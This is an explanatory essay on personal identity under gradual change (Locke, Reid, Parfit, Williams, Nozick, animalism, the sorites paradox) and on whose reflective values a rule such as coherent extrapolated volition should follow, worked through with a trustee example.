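# Personal identity under gradual change and whose values are extrapolated

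## The decision to be made and the terms it needs

Personal identity is the philosophical study of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Value extrapolation means working out what someone would want with more knowledge, more thought and better self-understanding. Personal identity matters to value extrapolation because people change. Someone writes a rule such as "do what these people would want on reflection", and by the time anyone applies it those people have changed, often through steps so small that no single one seemed to matter. Whoever applies the rule then has to decide whose wants it refers to.

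Suppose Ruth, aged thirty, puts her savings into a fund and instructs a trustee to spend the money over the next forty years as she would want on reflection. She cares most about hospitals in poor countries. The trustee sees her every January and finds her outlook almost exactly the same as the year before, but the small changes add up, and by sixty she cares most about restoring old churches. Extrapolating from her values at thirty would probably lead the trustee to fund hospitals, and from her values at sixty, churches, though knowing more might change what she wanted at either age.

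A rule that names a whole population has the same difficulty and must also account for turnover, the loss of old members and the arrival of new ones. The values of a town, or of humanity, can change because its members change their minds or because of turnover. Value drift is gradual change in what a person or population values, whatever the cause and whether or not it is an improvement.

### Two senses of "the same"

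Two things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, illustrates the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball.

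Ordinary talk about people mixes the two senses. Parfit's example is the remark "Since her accident, she is no longer the same person", which makes sense because "she" refers to one woman, before and after, whose character has changed. Likewise, someone who expects to be a different person after marrying does not thereby expect to stop existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* finds the same confusion in a passage by Bertrand Russell on life after death, where Russell moves from whether a man will still exist to whether he is "the same person as he was yesterday". Anyone who calls Ruth a different person from the one she used to be assumes that she existed back then. The trustee who hears this has learned that her character changed, but has no reason yet to think that the Ruth who set up the fund is gone.

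The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* also sets out the strict logic of numerical identity. Everything is identical with itself. If *a* is identical with *b*, then *b* is identical with *a*. Identity is transitive, so if *a* is identical with *b*, and *b* with *c*, then *a* is identical with *c*. It also obeys Leibniz's Law, which says that if *a* is identical with *b*, everything true of *a* is true of *b*. The usual way to resolve this law's apparent conflict with change is to date the facts, so that one and the same ball is white on Monday and red on Tuesday.

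Identity is transitive. If Ruth at thirty is identical with Ruth at thirty-one, and so on for each year, then Ruth at thirty is identical with Ruth at sixty. Similarity is not transitive, since each year's Ruth can be very similar to the last while Ruth at sixty hardly resembles Ruth at thirty. This causes trouble for the view that a later person is the same person *because* she is similar enough to the earlier one, since that view bases a transitive relation on one that is not transitive.

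### Extrapolating what someone wants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces value extrapolation with an example of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him, because he wanted the diamond and would have asked for box B if he had known where it was. Yudkowsky uses "decision" for what Fred actually chooses and "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

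To reach that verdict, the helper has imagined a Fred who knows where the diamond is. This hypothetical improved version of a person is the idealised self. In the diamond case, the idealised Fred is so close to the real one that the step is easy to miss. Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the helper wants to know what code he would choose for a benevolent artificial intelligence. Fred would need years of schooling, new skills and answers to moral questions he does not know how to ask. Small accidents along the way might lead him to write quite different programs. Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognise any of the men he might become.

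He calls the gap "distance" and marks off three ranges of it:

- At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it.
- At medium distance, he would need long education and argument first, and the wish would then seem obvious in hindsight.
- At long distance, the wish would be incomprehensible to him.

Gradual change therefore affects a rule like the trustee's at two points. Ruth changes in the world as she lives through her thirties and forties. She also changes inside the extrapolation, where imagined years can alter her as much as real ones, even if the trustee carries out the instruction on the afternoon he receives it. When a correspondent asked Yudkowsky how the extrapolation would work, he described the ideal that the calculation approximates: insert new knowledge into a person's mind, have the person sit and think for a year, and watch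 what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies this to everyone at once, as a goal for a future AI far more capable than people. The goal is what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in each other's company. The AI acts on these improved wishes only to the extent that they are predictable and agree with each other. People's wishes also determine which of their desires go into the calculation and how to interpret the result.

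The clause about the people they wish they were separates volition from decision more than any other. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. Inspecting Fred's mind would show that his real motive is hatred of Steve, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, though he admits that this is already a medium-distance extrapolation.

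Agreement between people depends on the strength of their preferences as well as the number of people who hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Where people's future wishes are unsettled, the AI should keep their options open.

Yudkowsky called parts of this provisional and meant the whole as a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the outline. The AI would do what currently existing humans would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control, to whatever extent most of them would then want the same things. An extrapolation base is the set of people from whom an extrapolation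 starts. Both versions use the humans alive at the time, so the date when someone draws up the list affects who is on it and what they are like.

According to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, the closest earlier ideas in ethics are the ideal-adviser theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton and the "reflective equilibrium" of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Ideal-adviser theories define a person's good by what an informed version of that person would want. To reach reflective equilibrium, someone adjusts their principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit.

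### The heap

Ruth's case has the form of a very old puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and derives the name from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". With sand it goes like this:

1. First premise: 1,000,000 grains of sand make a heap.
2. Step premise: for any number *n* greater than 1, if *n* grains make a heap, then *n* − 1 grains make a heap.
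3. Conclusion: 1 grain of sand makes a heap.

The first premise and one use of the step premise imply that 999,999 grains make a heap. A second use implies that 999,998 do, and after 999,999 uses the conclusion is that a single grain is a heap. This is absurd, yet both premises look true and each inference is very simple. The argument also works in reverse. If one grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then a million grains are not a heap either.

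An argument of this kind needs a sorites series, which is a series of cases that meets three conditions. The cases are ordered along some dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as the number of grains. Neighbouring cases differ so little that the word seems to apply to both or to neither. The word clearly applies at one end of the series and clearly fails to apply at the other. Denying the step premise would block the argument, but it seems to commit whoever denies it to some exact number of grains at which a heap becomes a non-heap, and nobody can name one. Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument has a fault, but they disagree about where it lies.

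The argument about the sand also applies to Ruth's values. At thirty she has the values with which she set up the fund. The next premise is that if she has those values on one day, she has them on the next. Applying that premise about 11,000 times leads to the conclusion that she still has them at sixty, which is plainly false.

The parallel argument about numerical identity has the same form, but nearly everyone accepts its conclusion. Ruth was Ruth on the day she set up the fund. If the woman who wakes up on one day is Ruth, so is the woman who wakes up on the next. Therefore, the woman of sixty is Ruth. An ordinary life supplies a sorites series for "has the same values", but it may not supply one for "is the same person", because it may end with no clear case of a different person. A real puzzle about numerical identity requires more extreme changes, or a population in which the last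 of the original members has died.

The puzzle also arises in practice. If a trustee starts each January from the previous January's values and asks only whether anything important has changed since then, the answer will be "no" thirty times, and the trustee will end up with churches. If the trustee instead compares each January's values with the original instruction, they will at some point have to say that the values are no longer the same, but they won't be able to justify choosing that January over the one before.

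### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who objects that Ruth "isn't the woman who set up the fund" may be raising any of these questions:

- Is this the same person, or the same population?
- Should its present values count?
- Was the change a good one?

Whether someone is still the same person, whether her present wishes govern, and whether she has changed for the worse are separate questions. Her present wishes don't automatically govern because she is the same person, and a change for the worse doesn't by itself mean she is no longer herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity also separates what it takes for someone to continue existing from why that should matter, and it warns that many discussions leave it unclear which question is at stake.

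Variations on Ruth's story show that whether she is the same person, whether her wishes should direct the fund, and whether she has changed for the better are separate questions. If she spends ten years in a bitter lawsuit and comes out caring only about herself, she is the same woman, and many people would hold that a competent adult's present wishes govern her own money, but she has changed for the worse. If her brother secretly gives her a drug that makes her permanently more generous, she is still the same woman and the change may well be for the better, but the trustee has good reason to doubt that wishes produced this way should direct the fund. If Ruth dies and the fund passes to her daughter, the daughter is a different person whose wishes now count, whether or not her tastes are better than her mother's. One can dispute any of these verdicts, but deciding whether the drug improved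 Ruth would not settle whether she is the same woman.

The temptation is stronger with populations, because the people at the two ends of a long change often disapprove of each other. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might rejoice that slavery had ended, others would be appalled that federal law had imposed abolition on every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from marriage between black and white people. He uses the case to cast doubt on giving the past a veto over the future, and it is good evidence that a change can horrify people at the start without being bad. But as Arbital notes, not every change is an improvement, and approval at the end does not make it one, since the process that altered the values also produced the approval.

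The clearest case of bad change with no loss of identity is a pill that makes people want to kill. On the view set out on LessWrong, killing does not become right for someone who takes the pill, because that person now wants something other than what is right. This verdict is easy to accept, but the theory behind it ties what someone means by "right" to an extrapolation of their mind at one moment. The choice of moment therefore matters, and a slow change over thirty years offers no choice as obvious as the moment before the pill.

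### The order of the decisions

Anyone who has to apply a rule of the form "do what these people would want on reflection", or to judge how someone else has applied it, faces a run of decisions in which the earlier answers limit the later ones:

1. Which relation makes a later person the same person: a continuing body, a chain of memories and character, or something else.
2. Whether that relation still gives believable answers along a series of small changes.
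3. What to do where it gives neither a yes nor a no, and whether a matter of degree can take the place of identity there.
4. Whether a change in someone's values counts for more than a change in their memory, habits or body.
5. Whether an idealised self still speaks for the person it came from.
6. When a population that has gone through turnover and value drift is still the same population.
7. Whose values count, and as of what date.
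8. Whether it matters how a change came about, for instance through argument, ageing or manipulation.
9. How much the result depends on the choice of extrapolation base, since a disagreement about the base matters little if every plausible base leads to the same place.

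## Choosing what makes a later person the same person

Nearly everyone would agree that Ruth at sixty is the woman who set up the fund at thirty, but philosophers disagree about what makes that true. She has the same brain and the same living body, she remembers signing the papers, and her outlook at sixty developed gradually from her outlook at thirty. In an ordinary life all of these are true at once, so people seldom need to ask which one makes her the same person. The trustee has a reason to ask, because some of these facts are closely related to what Ruth values and others are unrelated to it.

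### Locke's memory account and its critics

The modern debate begins with *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter that John Locke added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke argues that what makes something the same over time depends on what kind of thing it is. A lump of matter stays the same lump only while it keeps the same particles. An oak constantly exchanges its particles but stays the same oak because the same life continues through the changes, and this is also true of a horse or a human animal. A person, though, is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places", and it does this through consciousness. So a person's identity extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions.

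Most readers take Locke's consciousness of the past to mean memory. On this reading, Ruth is the person who signed the papers if she can remember signing them, and neither her body nor her character matters. She would still be the signer if she came to despise hospitals, but not if she forgot the signing, even if she cared about hospitals as much as ever. Locke accepted odd results because he thought of "person" as a legal and moral term. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains, he wanted to know which past actions someone must answer for, and he noted that human law does not punish a sober man for what he did while mad.

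Forgetting is the obvious difficulty. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, remarks that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning, and plainly he did put it on. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), turned forgetting into a contradiction. His example follows one man through three stages:

1. A boy gets a beating at school for robbing an orchard.
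2. As a young officer in his first campaign, he captures an enemy standard. He remembers the beating.
3. Late in life he becomes a general. He remembers capturing the standard but has lost all memory of the beating.

The officer remembers the beating he received as a boy, and the general remembers what the officer did, so by Locke's test the officer is the boy and the general is the officer. Identity is transitive, so the general is also the boy. But the general cannot remember the beating, so by the same test he is not the boy. Memory, like similarity, is not transitive, so identity cannot consist in memory.

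Reid also complained that consciousness is never the same for two minutes, so on Locke's account nobody would last long enough to deserve punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a misreading. Locke requires a certain relation between the later person and the earlier one, and that relation can hold between two quite different states of mind. Another of Reid's complaints is harder to dismiss. The general's memory is his evidence that he captured the standard, and it seems backwards to hold that the evidence makes him the man who did it.

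Joseph Butler, an English bishop, had made a related charge fifty years earlier in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He argued that consciousness of personal identity presupposes identity and so cannot constitute it. Suppose two women seem to remember signing Ruth's papers, one because she signed them and the other because she is deluded. Locke must count only the real memory, but in ordinary usage a real memory of doing something is a memory of what one did oneself. Saying that a woman is the signer because she remembers signing therefore assumes that she is the signer, and cannot explain what makes her so.

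The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker answered this charge in 1970 by defining quasi-memory, a wider notion than memory that leaves open who had the experience. In Parfit's version, someone has an accurate quasi-memory if she seems to remember having an experience, somebody did have that experience, and her apparent memory depends causally on it in the right kind of way. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences.

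In Parfit's illustration, Jane lets surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain, and she wakes seeming to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul remembers the lightning and has kept the newspaper that reported it, so Jane can conclude that she has an accurate quasi-memory of how it looked to him. The philosopher Gareth Evans objected that someone who knew nothing of the surgery would only be guessing about the past. Parfit accepts this, but Jane knows where her apparent memories came from.

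Quasi-memory removes the circularity from Locke's account of personal identity, and David Wiggins, in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness*, also thought that philosophers should be slow to call the account irreparable. But having one of Paul's memories does not make Jane Paul, so a repaired version of the account has to require many links between the earlier and later person.

### Parfit's definitions

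Parfit's repair has two other parts. It replaces direct memory with a chain, so that the general counts as the boy because the officer stands between them. It also adds other kinds of link, such as the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, a desire or a trait of character. Someone with complete amnesia might then survive through everything that she had not lost. His definitions are as follows:

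- Psychological connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". It comes in degrees, from a single connection to several thousand.
- Strong connectedness is the holding of enough direct connections. Parfit thinks that nobody can plausibly draw a precise line, but he counts it as enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.
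- Psychological continuity is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness".

Strong connectedness cannot be the criterion of identity because, unlike identity, it is not transitive. Each day Parfit is strongly connected to himself the day before, but he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago. Continuity is transitive, because two chains of strong connectedness joined end to end make a longer chain. In an earlier essay, Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being related to someone, as even a distant cousin is, and connectedness to being closely related, which is a matter of degree.

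He calls the resulting view the Psychological Criterion. On this view, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if she is psychologically continuous with that past person, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no other person is also psychologically continuous with that past person. Identity consists only in these facts.

The clause about a different person rules out branching. Suppose a machine records every cell in Ruth's body, destroys the body and builds an exact copy in Paris. The copy is psychologically continuous with her. If the machine also builds a copy in Rome, that copy is too. The copies cannot both be Ruth, because they would then be the same person, and they are two people. Parfit's clause implies that neither is Ruth. It also implies that whether the copy in Paris is Ruth depends on whether the machine built another in Rome, which many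 people find hard to accept. Parfit himself went on to argue that identity is not what matters in survival.

The criterion has three versions, which differ in what they count as "the right kind of cause". The Narrow version requires the normal cause, the Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest accepts any cause. On the Narrow version, even a radical change of character preserves continuity of character if it comes from growing older, from the person's response to experience or from her own deliberate efforts. A radical and unwanted change does not preserve it if someone produces the change by tampering directly with her brain. Ruth's ten bitter years in court therefore count as a normal cause, and her brother's secret drug probably does not. However, she would still have her memories and most of her beliefs after the drug, so a defender of the Narrow version could reasonably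 say that she was still Ruth.

### Thirty-five years at two per cent a year

A calculation shows how much continuity and strong connectedness can differ. Suppose that 98 per cent of the remaining direct links between Ruth on her thirtieth birthday and her immediate past survive each year, and that the threshold for strong connectedness is half the original total. After *n* years, the share left is 0.98 to the power *n*.

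| Years after Ruth is thirty | Share of the original links left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |

Ruth keeps forming new memories, beliefs and plans, so the same calculation applies from any starting year, and neighbouring years always share 98 per cent of their links. Parfit sets his threshold over a day, not a year, but a loss of 2 per cent a year is only about one link in 18,000 a day, so the chain never comes close to breaking. At sixty-five, Ruth is psychologically continuous with herself at thirty but no longer strongly connected to that earlier self. Under the Psychological Criterion, she is the same person if nobody else is continuous with her earlier self.

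On these figures, someone who lived another 228 years would keep about 1 per cent of her original links and would still be the same person. So continuity allows a complete change of character as long as it is slow enough. A sudden change could break the chain by removing more than half of the links in a day.

The figure of thirty-five years depends on the assumed rate. If 99 per cent of the links survived each year, strong connectedness would lapse in the sixty-ninth year, and at 95 per cent it would lapse in the fourteenth. There is also no agreed way to count the links. Parfit would give more weight to links that differ from person to person, since all English speakers share a vast number of memories of how to speak the language, and these reveal little about who someone is. For the trustee, a further problem is that a count across Ruth's whole mind can stay high after she has lost the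 one link that matters to the fund. At sixty she still has about 55 per cent of her original links, but her preference for hospitals over churches is not among them.

### Bodies, brains and animals

People judge most things to be the same by following them through space and time. Parfit's example is a wooden ship that workers repair in harbour over fifty years, until none of the original wood remains. It is the same ship because there was a ship there throughout. The Physical Criterion applies this idea to people, but requires only the brain to continue, not the whole body, since someone on a heart-lung machine can survive without many other parts. Under this criterion, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if enough of that past person's brain has continued to exist and is now hers, and no different person also has enough of it. "Enough" means enough to be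 the brain of a living person.

The Physical Criterion has much in its favour. It treats people as we treat other physical things, it easily explains survival through total amnesia, and it fits how the trustee recognises Ruth each January, by looking at her. It also gives the same answer as the Narrow psychological version in most cases, because the brain is part of the normal cause of memory and character. The two differ when psychological continuity fails inside a living brain. On the Physical Criterion, Ruth survives any change of character in the same brain, whether it takes thirty years or one night.

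That conclusion needs some defence, because physical continuity does not always preserve a thing. A butterfly is the same organism that was once an egg, a caterpillar and a chrysalis. But if an artist gradually repaints a self-portrait until it shows his father, he has destroyed the self-portrait, even though the two pictures resemble each other more than a caterpillar resembles a butterfly. Anyone who thinks Ruth survives a total change of character has to think a person is more like the butterfly than the painting.

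Animalism supplies a reason to think so. On this view, developed in large part by Eric Olson, each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. This is close to Locke's account of the "same man", applied to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of the considerations in its favour. Most people would agree that they were once a foetus, and a foetus has no memories or intentions to start a psychological chain. Most would also agree that someone who falls into a permanent vegetative state is still there, although their psychology has gone. If so, being a person is like being a teenager, a stage that a human being enters and may leave. Olson also argues that wherever there is a human person there is a human animal, which has a working brain and seems able to think. If Ruth were not the animal in her chair, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and it is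 hard to see how she could know which one she was.

The main objection comes from a transplant case. Suppose that surgeons move Ruth's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain on which memory and thought depend, into another woman's empty skull, and keep the rest of Ruth's body alive. The recipient remembers the fund and wants to carry out Ruth's plans. Most people judge that she is Ruth. An animalist has to reply that Ruth is the mindless body left behind and that the recipient is mistaken about who she is. David DeGrazia, who defends a biological account, admits that this is a problem for it, but he replies that in the world as we know it, the account fits our practical concerns far better than such cases suggest. That is a fair answer for a trustee, who will never face such a case, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants to know why identity matters to those concerns.

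For an animalist, then, no change of character affects identity, no matter how complete it is or how it came about, so Ruth would still be the same person if she lost all her values.

### Identity as a further fact

All of these accounts are Reductionist in Parfit's sense. They explain identity through more particular facts about brains, bodies or chains of memory that one can describe without assuming who is who. Non-Reductionists think that identity is a further fact. In the best-known version, each person is a soul or some other entity distinct from the brain and the body. Some Non-Reductionists reject such entities but still deny that identity consists in physical or psychological continuity. Roderick Chisholm defended a self that is strictly identical over time. *No Self to Be Found* (Giles 1989) groups him with Butler and Reid. Richard Swinburne holds that bodily and mental continuity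 are evidence of identity but that identity is something more.

Butler gives one of the better arguments for the view. He observes that when a man swears a tree has stood in the same place for fifty years, he means that it is the same for purposes of property and everyday life, though it may not share a single particle with the earlier tree. People seem to want something stricter when they ask whether they will be alive next year. Parfit concedes that most of us also think "Am I about to die?" must have a yes or no answer in any conceivable case, but he argues that this could be true only if we were separately existing entities. He takes that as a reason to give up the belief. Someone more certain of the belief than of Parfit's other premises could instead keep it and conclude that we are such entities.

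Nobody could tell whether the further fact held. Locke and Kant both noticed that a series of souls might each pass its memories to the next, so that each would feel it had been there from the beginning. If Ruth had received a new soul on her fortieth birthday, neither she nor the trustee would have any sign of it. Parfit concludes that our experiences give us no reason to believe in such things.

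On this view, a change of character, slow or sudden, does not in itself affect identity. Ruth is the same person even with entirely new values if the further fact holds, and without it the later person is someone else, even if she has all of Ruth's values and memories.

### The closest continuer

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a later person is the same person as an earlier one if her properties causally depend on the earlier person's, if she continues the earlier person more closely than anyone else does, and if she is close enough. He illustrated this with a group. Suppose that the Vienna Circle, a club of philosophers, had twenty members when the Nazis drove it out, and that three of them went on meeting in Istanbul. They hear that all the others are dead and conclude that they are now the Vienna Circle. Later they learn that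 nine members had reached America and kept up the Circle's meetings and programme. On Nozick's account, the American group was the Vienna Circle because it continued the original more closely, and the Istanbul group was an offshoot.

The theory handles branching more flexibly than Parfit's clause. If one of two successors is clearly closer to the original person, she is that person, and only a tie means that neither is. But the theory has the same drawback as the clause, since whether someone is Ruth can depend on another successor she has never met.

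Under the closest-continuer theory, whether someone remains the same person through slow change depends on what counts towards closeness. Ruth at sixty has no rivals, so she only needs to be close enough to Ruth at thirty. If bodily continuity has most of the weight, she is close enough however much her character has changed, but if values and memories have most of the weight, a total change of character could leave Ruth at thirty with no continuer. Comparing Ruth at thirty directly with Ruth at sixty also brings back the general's problem, because "close enough" is not transitive. Comparing her year by year avoids that problem, but the theory then gives much the same results as a continuity theory.

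### What philosophers think

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, 1,615 of whom gave a usable answer on personal identity. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 43.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19.1 per cent a biological view and 14.9 per cent a further-fact view, while 31.6 per cent chose "other". The percentages add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse several views.

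The psychological view is the most popular, but it lacks a majority. Support for it seems to weaken when the original body is replaced. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, 35.2 per cent of respondents answered that the person survives and 40.1 per cent that the person dies. For a digital emulation that replaces the brain, 27.5 per cent chose survival and 54.2 per cent death. Some philosophers who favour a psychological view presumably think that continuity needs its normal cause. The survey did not ask about slow change of character, so it does not directly help the trustee, and majority opinion would not settle the question anyway.

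### Choosing a relation for attributing values

To attribute values to a person, we have to identify the person and then decide which wants are hers. The candidate criteria for personal identity are suited to different parts of this task.

Bodily and biological accounts are the easiest to apply. An official could list living human beings without examining anyone's memories, and the list would include infants and people with severe dementia, whom a demanding psychological test might leave out. These accounts are the natural way to apply a rule that covers "currently existing humans", such as the one in Arbital's version of coherent extrapolated volition. But a human organism can hold any values or none, so the trustee cannot work out what to fund just from knowing that Ruth is the same organism.

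Memory helps to interpret earlier wishes. At sixty, Ruth can explain what she meant by "hospitals in poor countries" and why she ruled out clinics at home. She may explain the old wish very well even though she no longer shares it, so memory alone is a poor guide to what she values now.

Continuity explains why the later values belong to Ruth. They grew out of the earlier ones through her own experience and thought, and anyone who believes that people are entitled to change their minds will want to give that some weight. But continuity does not rank her values at one age above those at another, because her values at thirty, forty-five and sixty are all connected in this way.

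The change that worries the trustee is a change in connectedness. Someone who wants to honour the instruction as Ruth gave it should ask how many of the concerns behind it she still has, and how strongly she holds them. The answer will be a matter of degree and will depend on which links the trustee counts, so the trustee cannot use connectedness instead of identity to draw up the list of people.

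On the further-fact view, there is a definite answer about who someone is, which would be valuable if anyone could find it out. In practice, a trustee who believed in souls would still judge by Ruth's body, memories and character, as everyone else does. The closest continuer theory is most useful when there are several claimants, such as when a town splits in two and both halves claim to speak for the original. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give shared values relative to shared territory or membership, and that decision may determine which half's claim succeeds.

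For Ruth, it makes sense to establish whose fund it is by using either the living body or psychological continuity, since the two almost always give the same answer in actual lives. The trustee can then judge how well her wishes at one age represent her wishes at another by measuring the connectedness of her values, not of her whole mind. Neither step determines which January to extrapolate from, because Ruth has different values at thirty and at sixty even though she is the same person.

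## Testing the choice on a series of small changes

Bodily and psychological accounts of identity agree about Ruth because her brain, memories and character have all lasted. To test which account holds when only some of these last, philosophers imagine operations that alter someone's mind or body by any amount, from almost nothing to everything. The trustee will never meet such a patient, but the imagined operations are useful because they provide a series of small steps from a clear case of the same person to a clear case of someone else. An ordinary life may not contain such a series.

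### One experiment described twice

In *The Self and the Future*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1970) imagines that two people, A and B, enter a machine that copies the information in each brain into the other. Each body ends up with the other person's memories and character. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that one of the two resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. He asks A and B to choose, on selfish grounds, which outcome each resulting person should get.

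Suppose A wants the money to go to the person with B's body, B wants the reverse, and the experimenter does what B wanted. The person with B's body is in pain, remembers choosing otherwise, and complains. The person with A's body is delighted and remembers choosing this outcome. It seems natural to conclude that A and B have swapped bodies, and that A chose wisely but was unlucky.

Williams then retells the story from the victim's side. A man learns that his captor will torture him tomorrow, and he is frightened. The captor adds that by then the man will have forgotten the warning and everything else, and will have false memories that fit another man's life. None of this is any comfort. People do wake from accidents with amnesia and in pain, and someone could go mad and suffer while believing that he was George IV. Yet the captor has described only what happens to A in the original experiment.

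Does it matter that B is there to receive A's memories? To find out, Williams sets out six versions, each of which ends with the torture of the person who has A's body:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories and his character changes.
3. A's character changes and he acquires fictitious memories.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. The captor copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
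6. The captor also copies A's character and memories into B.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in version 1. The steps from there to version 5 change only what goes into his head and where it comes from, and the step to version 6 changes only what happens to B. The person with A's body is therefore exactly alike in versions 5 and 6, so if he is not A in one, he is not A in the other. Nobody else in version 5 has a better claim to be A. Anyone who holds that A is the person with B's body in version 6 must therefore accept that A no longer exists in version 5, and must say at which earlier step he stopped existing.

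A's fear rests on the principle that a future pain will still be one's own whatever psychological changes come first, unless they prevent feeling altogether. Williams is tentative about this principle. He would advise a selfish A to pass the pain to the person with B's body, but he admits that this is risky and says of the principle that "we need to be shown what is wrong with it". Ninan (2021) observes in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that much of the later discussion concerns why imagining the case from the inside favours bodily continuity while imagining it from the outside favours psychological continuity.

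Williams chose pain because torture is about equally nasty whatever one's character, and this limits what his argument can do for the trustee. A man who is terrified of heights has reason to dread standing on a mountain tomorrow, but he loses most or all of that reason if he learns that his terror will be gone by then. A person's wishes about her money are much more like the fear of heights than like pain. Even if A survives all six operations, his old wants do not, so the argument could at most establish whose fund it is.

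### Parfit's three spectra

Parfit replaced Williams's few large steps with a long series of tiny ones, then applied the same reasoning to the body. He called each series a spectrum.

| Spectrum | What the surgeons vary | The far end | What it seems to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Memories and character, within the same living brain | Someone with Napoleon's character and apparent memories | Survival does not require psychological continuity |
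| Physical | The share of cells replaced with exact duplicates | A replica with the same psychology, made wholly of new matter | Survival does not require physical continuity |
| Combined | Both together, using cells unlike the originals | A replica of Greta Garbo at thirty | Identity can be indeterminate |

In the Psychological Spectrum, each switch the surgeon flips removes a few of the patient's memories, adds a few of Napoleon's, and slightly changes the patient's character. The patient obviously survives one switch. It is hard to believe that any one more switch would kill him, so he seems to survive all of them, even though none of his original psychology is left.

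In the Physical Spectrum, Parfit uses the same reasoning against bodily accounts. A patient could surely survive the replacement of 1 per cent of her cells. If she would not survive the replacement of all of them, some critical percentage separates survival from death. No experiment could reveal that percentage, because everyone who woke from such an operation would be inclined to believe that she was the original patient. Parfit reports that most people find it least implausible that she would survive whatever the percentage.

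The Combined Spectrum poses a problem even for someone who accepts both results and holds that either physical or psychological continuity is enough. At its far end, the surgeons have destroyed the patient's brain and body and built a copy of Garbo from other matter, so neither kind of continuity remains. According to Parfit, either there is a sharp borderline somewhere in the series, or there are middle cases in which the question of whether the resulting person is the patient has no answer.

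### The argument in a hundred steps

Suppose that Ruth is about to have one of 101 possible operations, numbered from 0 to 100. In case 0 the surgeons do nothing. In case 1 they replace 1 per cent of her cells with cells like Garbo's, which costs her a few memories and gives her a liking for acting. In case 50 they replace half, and in case 100 all of them. The argument runs as follows:

- Premise 1: the woman who wakes in case 0 is Ruth.
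- Premise 2: if the woman who wakes in case 0 is Ruth, the woman who wakes in case 1 is Ruth.
- Premise 3: if the woman who wakes in case 1 is Ruth, the woman who wakes in case 2 is Ruth.
- Premises 4 to 101 continue in the same way, up to: if the woman who wakes in case 99 is Ruth, the woman who wakes in case 100 is Ruth.
- Conclusion: the woman who wakes in case 100 is Ruth.

The conclusion is false. Each step toward it uses only *modus ponens*, which derives "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". The argument does not depend on the transitivity of identity, since every premise directly compares a woman who wakes with Ruth. Avoiding the conclusion therefore requires rejecting premise 1, rejecting at least one of the hundred conditional premises, or finding a fault in the reasoning.

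### A boundary that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson argues that exactly one of the conditionals is false. On his view, epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries and vagueness is a kind of ignorance. There is therefore a last case in which the woman is Ruth. If it is case 46, the false conditional is premise 48, which links cases 46 and 47.

Williamson argues that nobody can find the boundary because this kind of inexact knowledge needs a margin for error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone can know that the woman in one case is Ruth only if the woman in the next case is also Ruth. This condition fails at case 46, so anyone who gave the right answer there would be right by luck. The boundary depends on how people use the words, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out.

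This view is attractive because it keeps ordinary logic, and every claim about who is Ruth is either true or false. But it is hard to see how millions of speakers who have never considered such operations could have fixed a boundary at case 46. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that if we came across the correct rule for deriving a word's boundaries from its use, we could recognise it only by checking that it gave the right boundaries, which we do not know.

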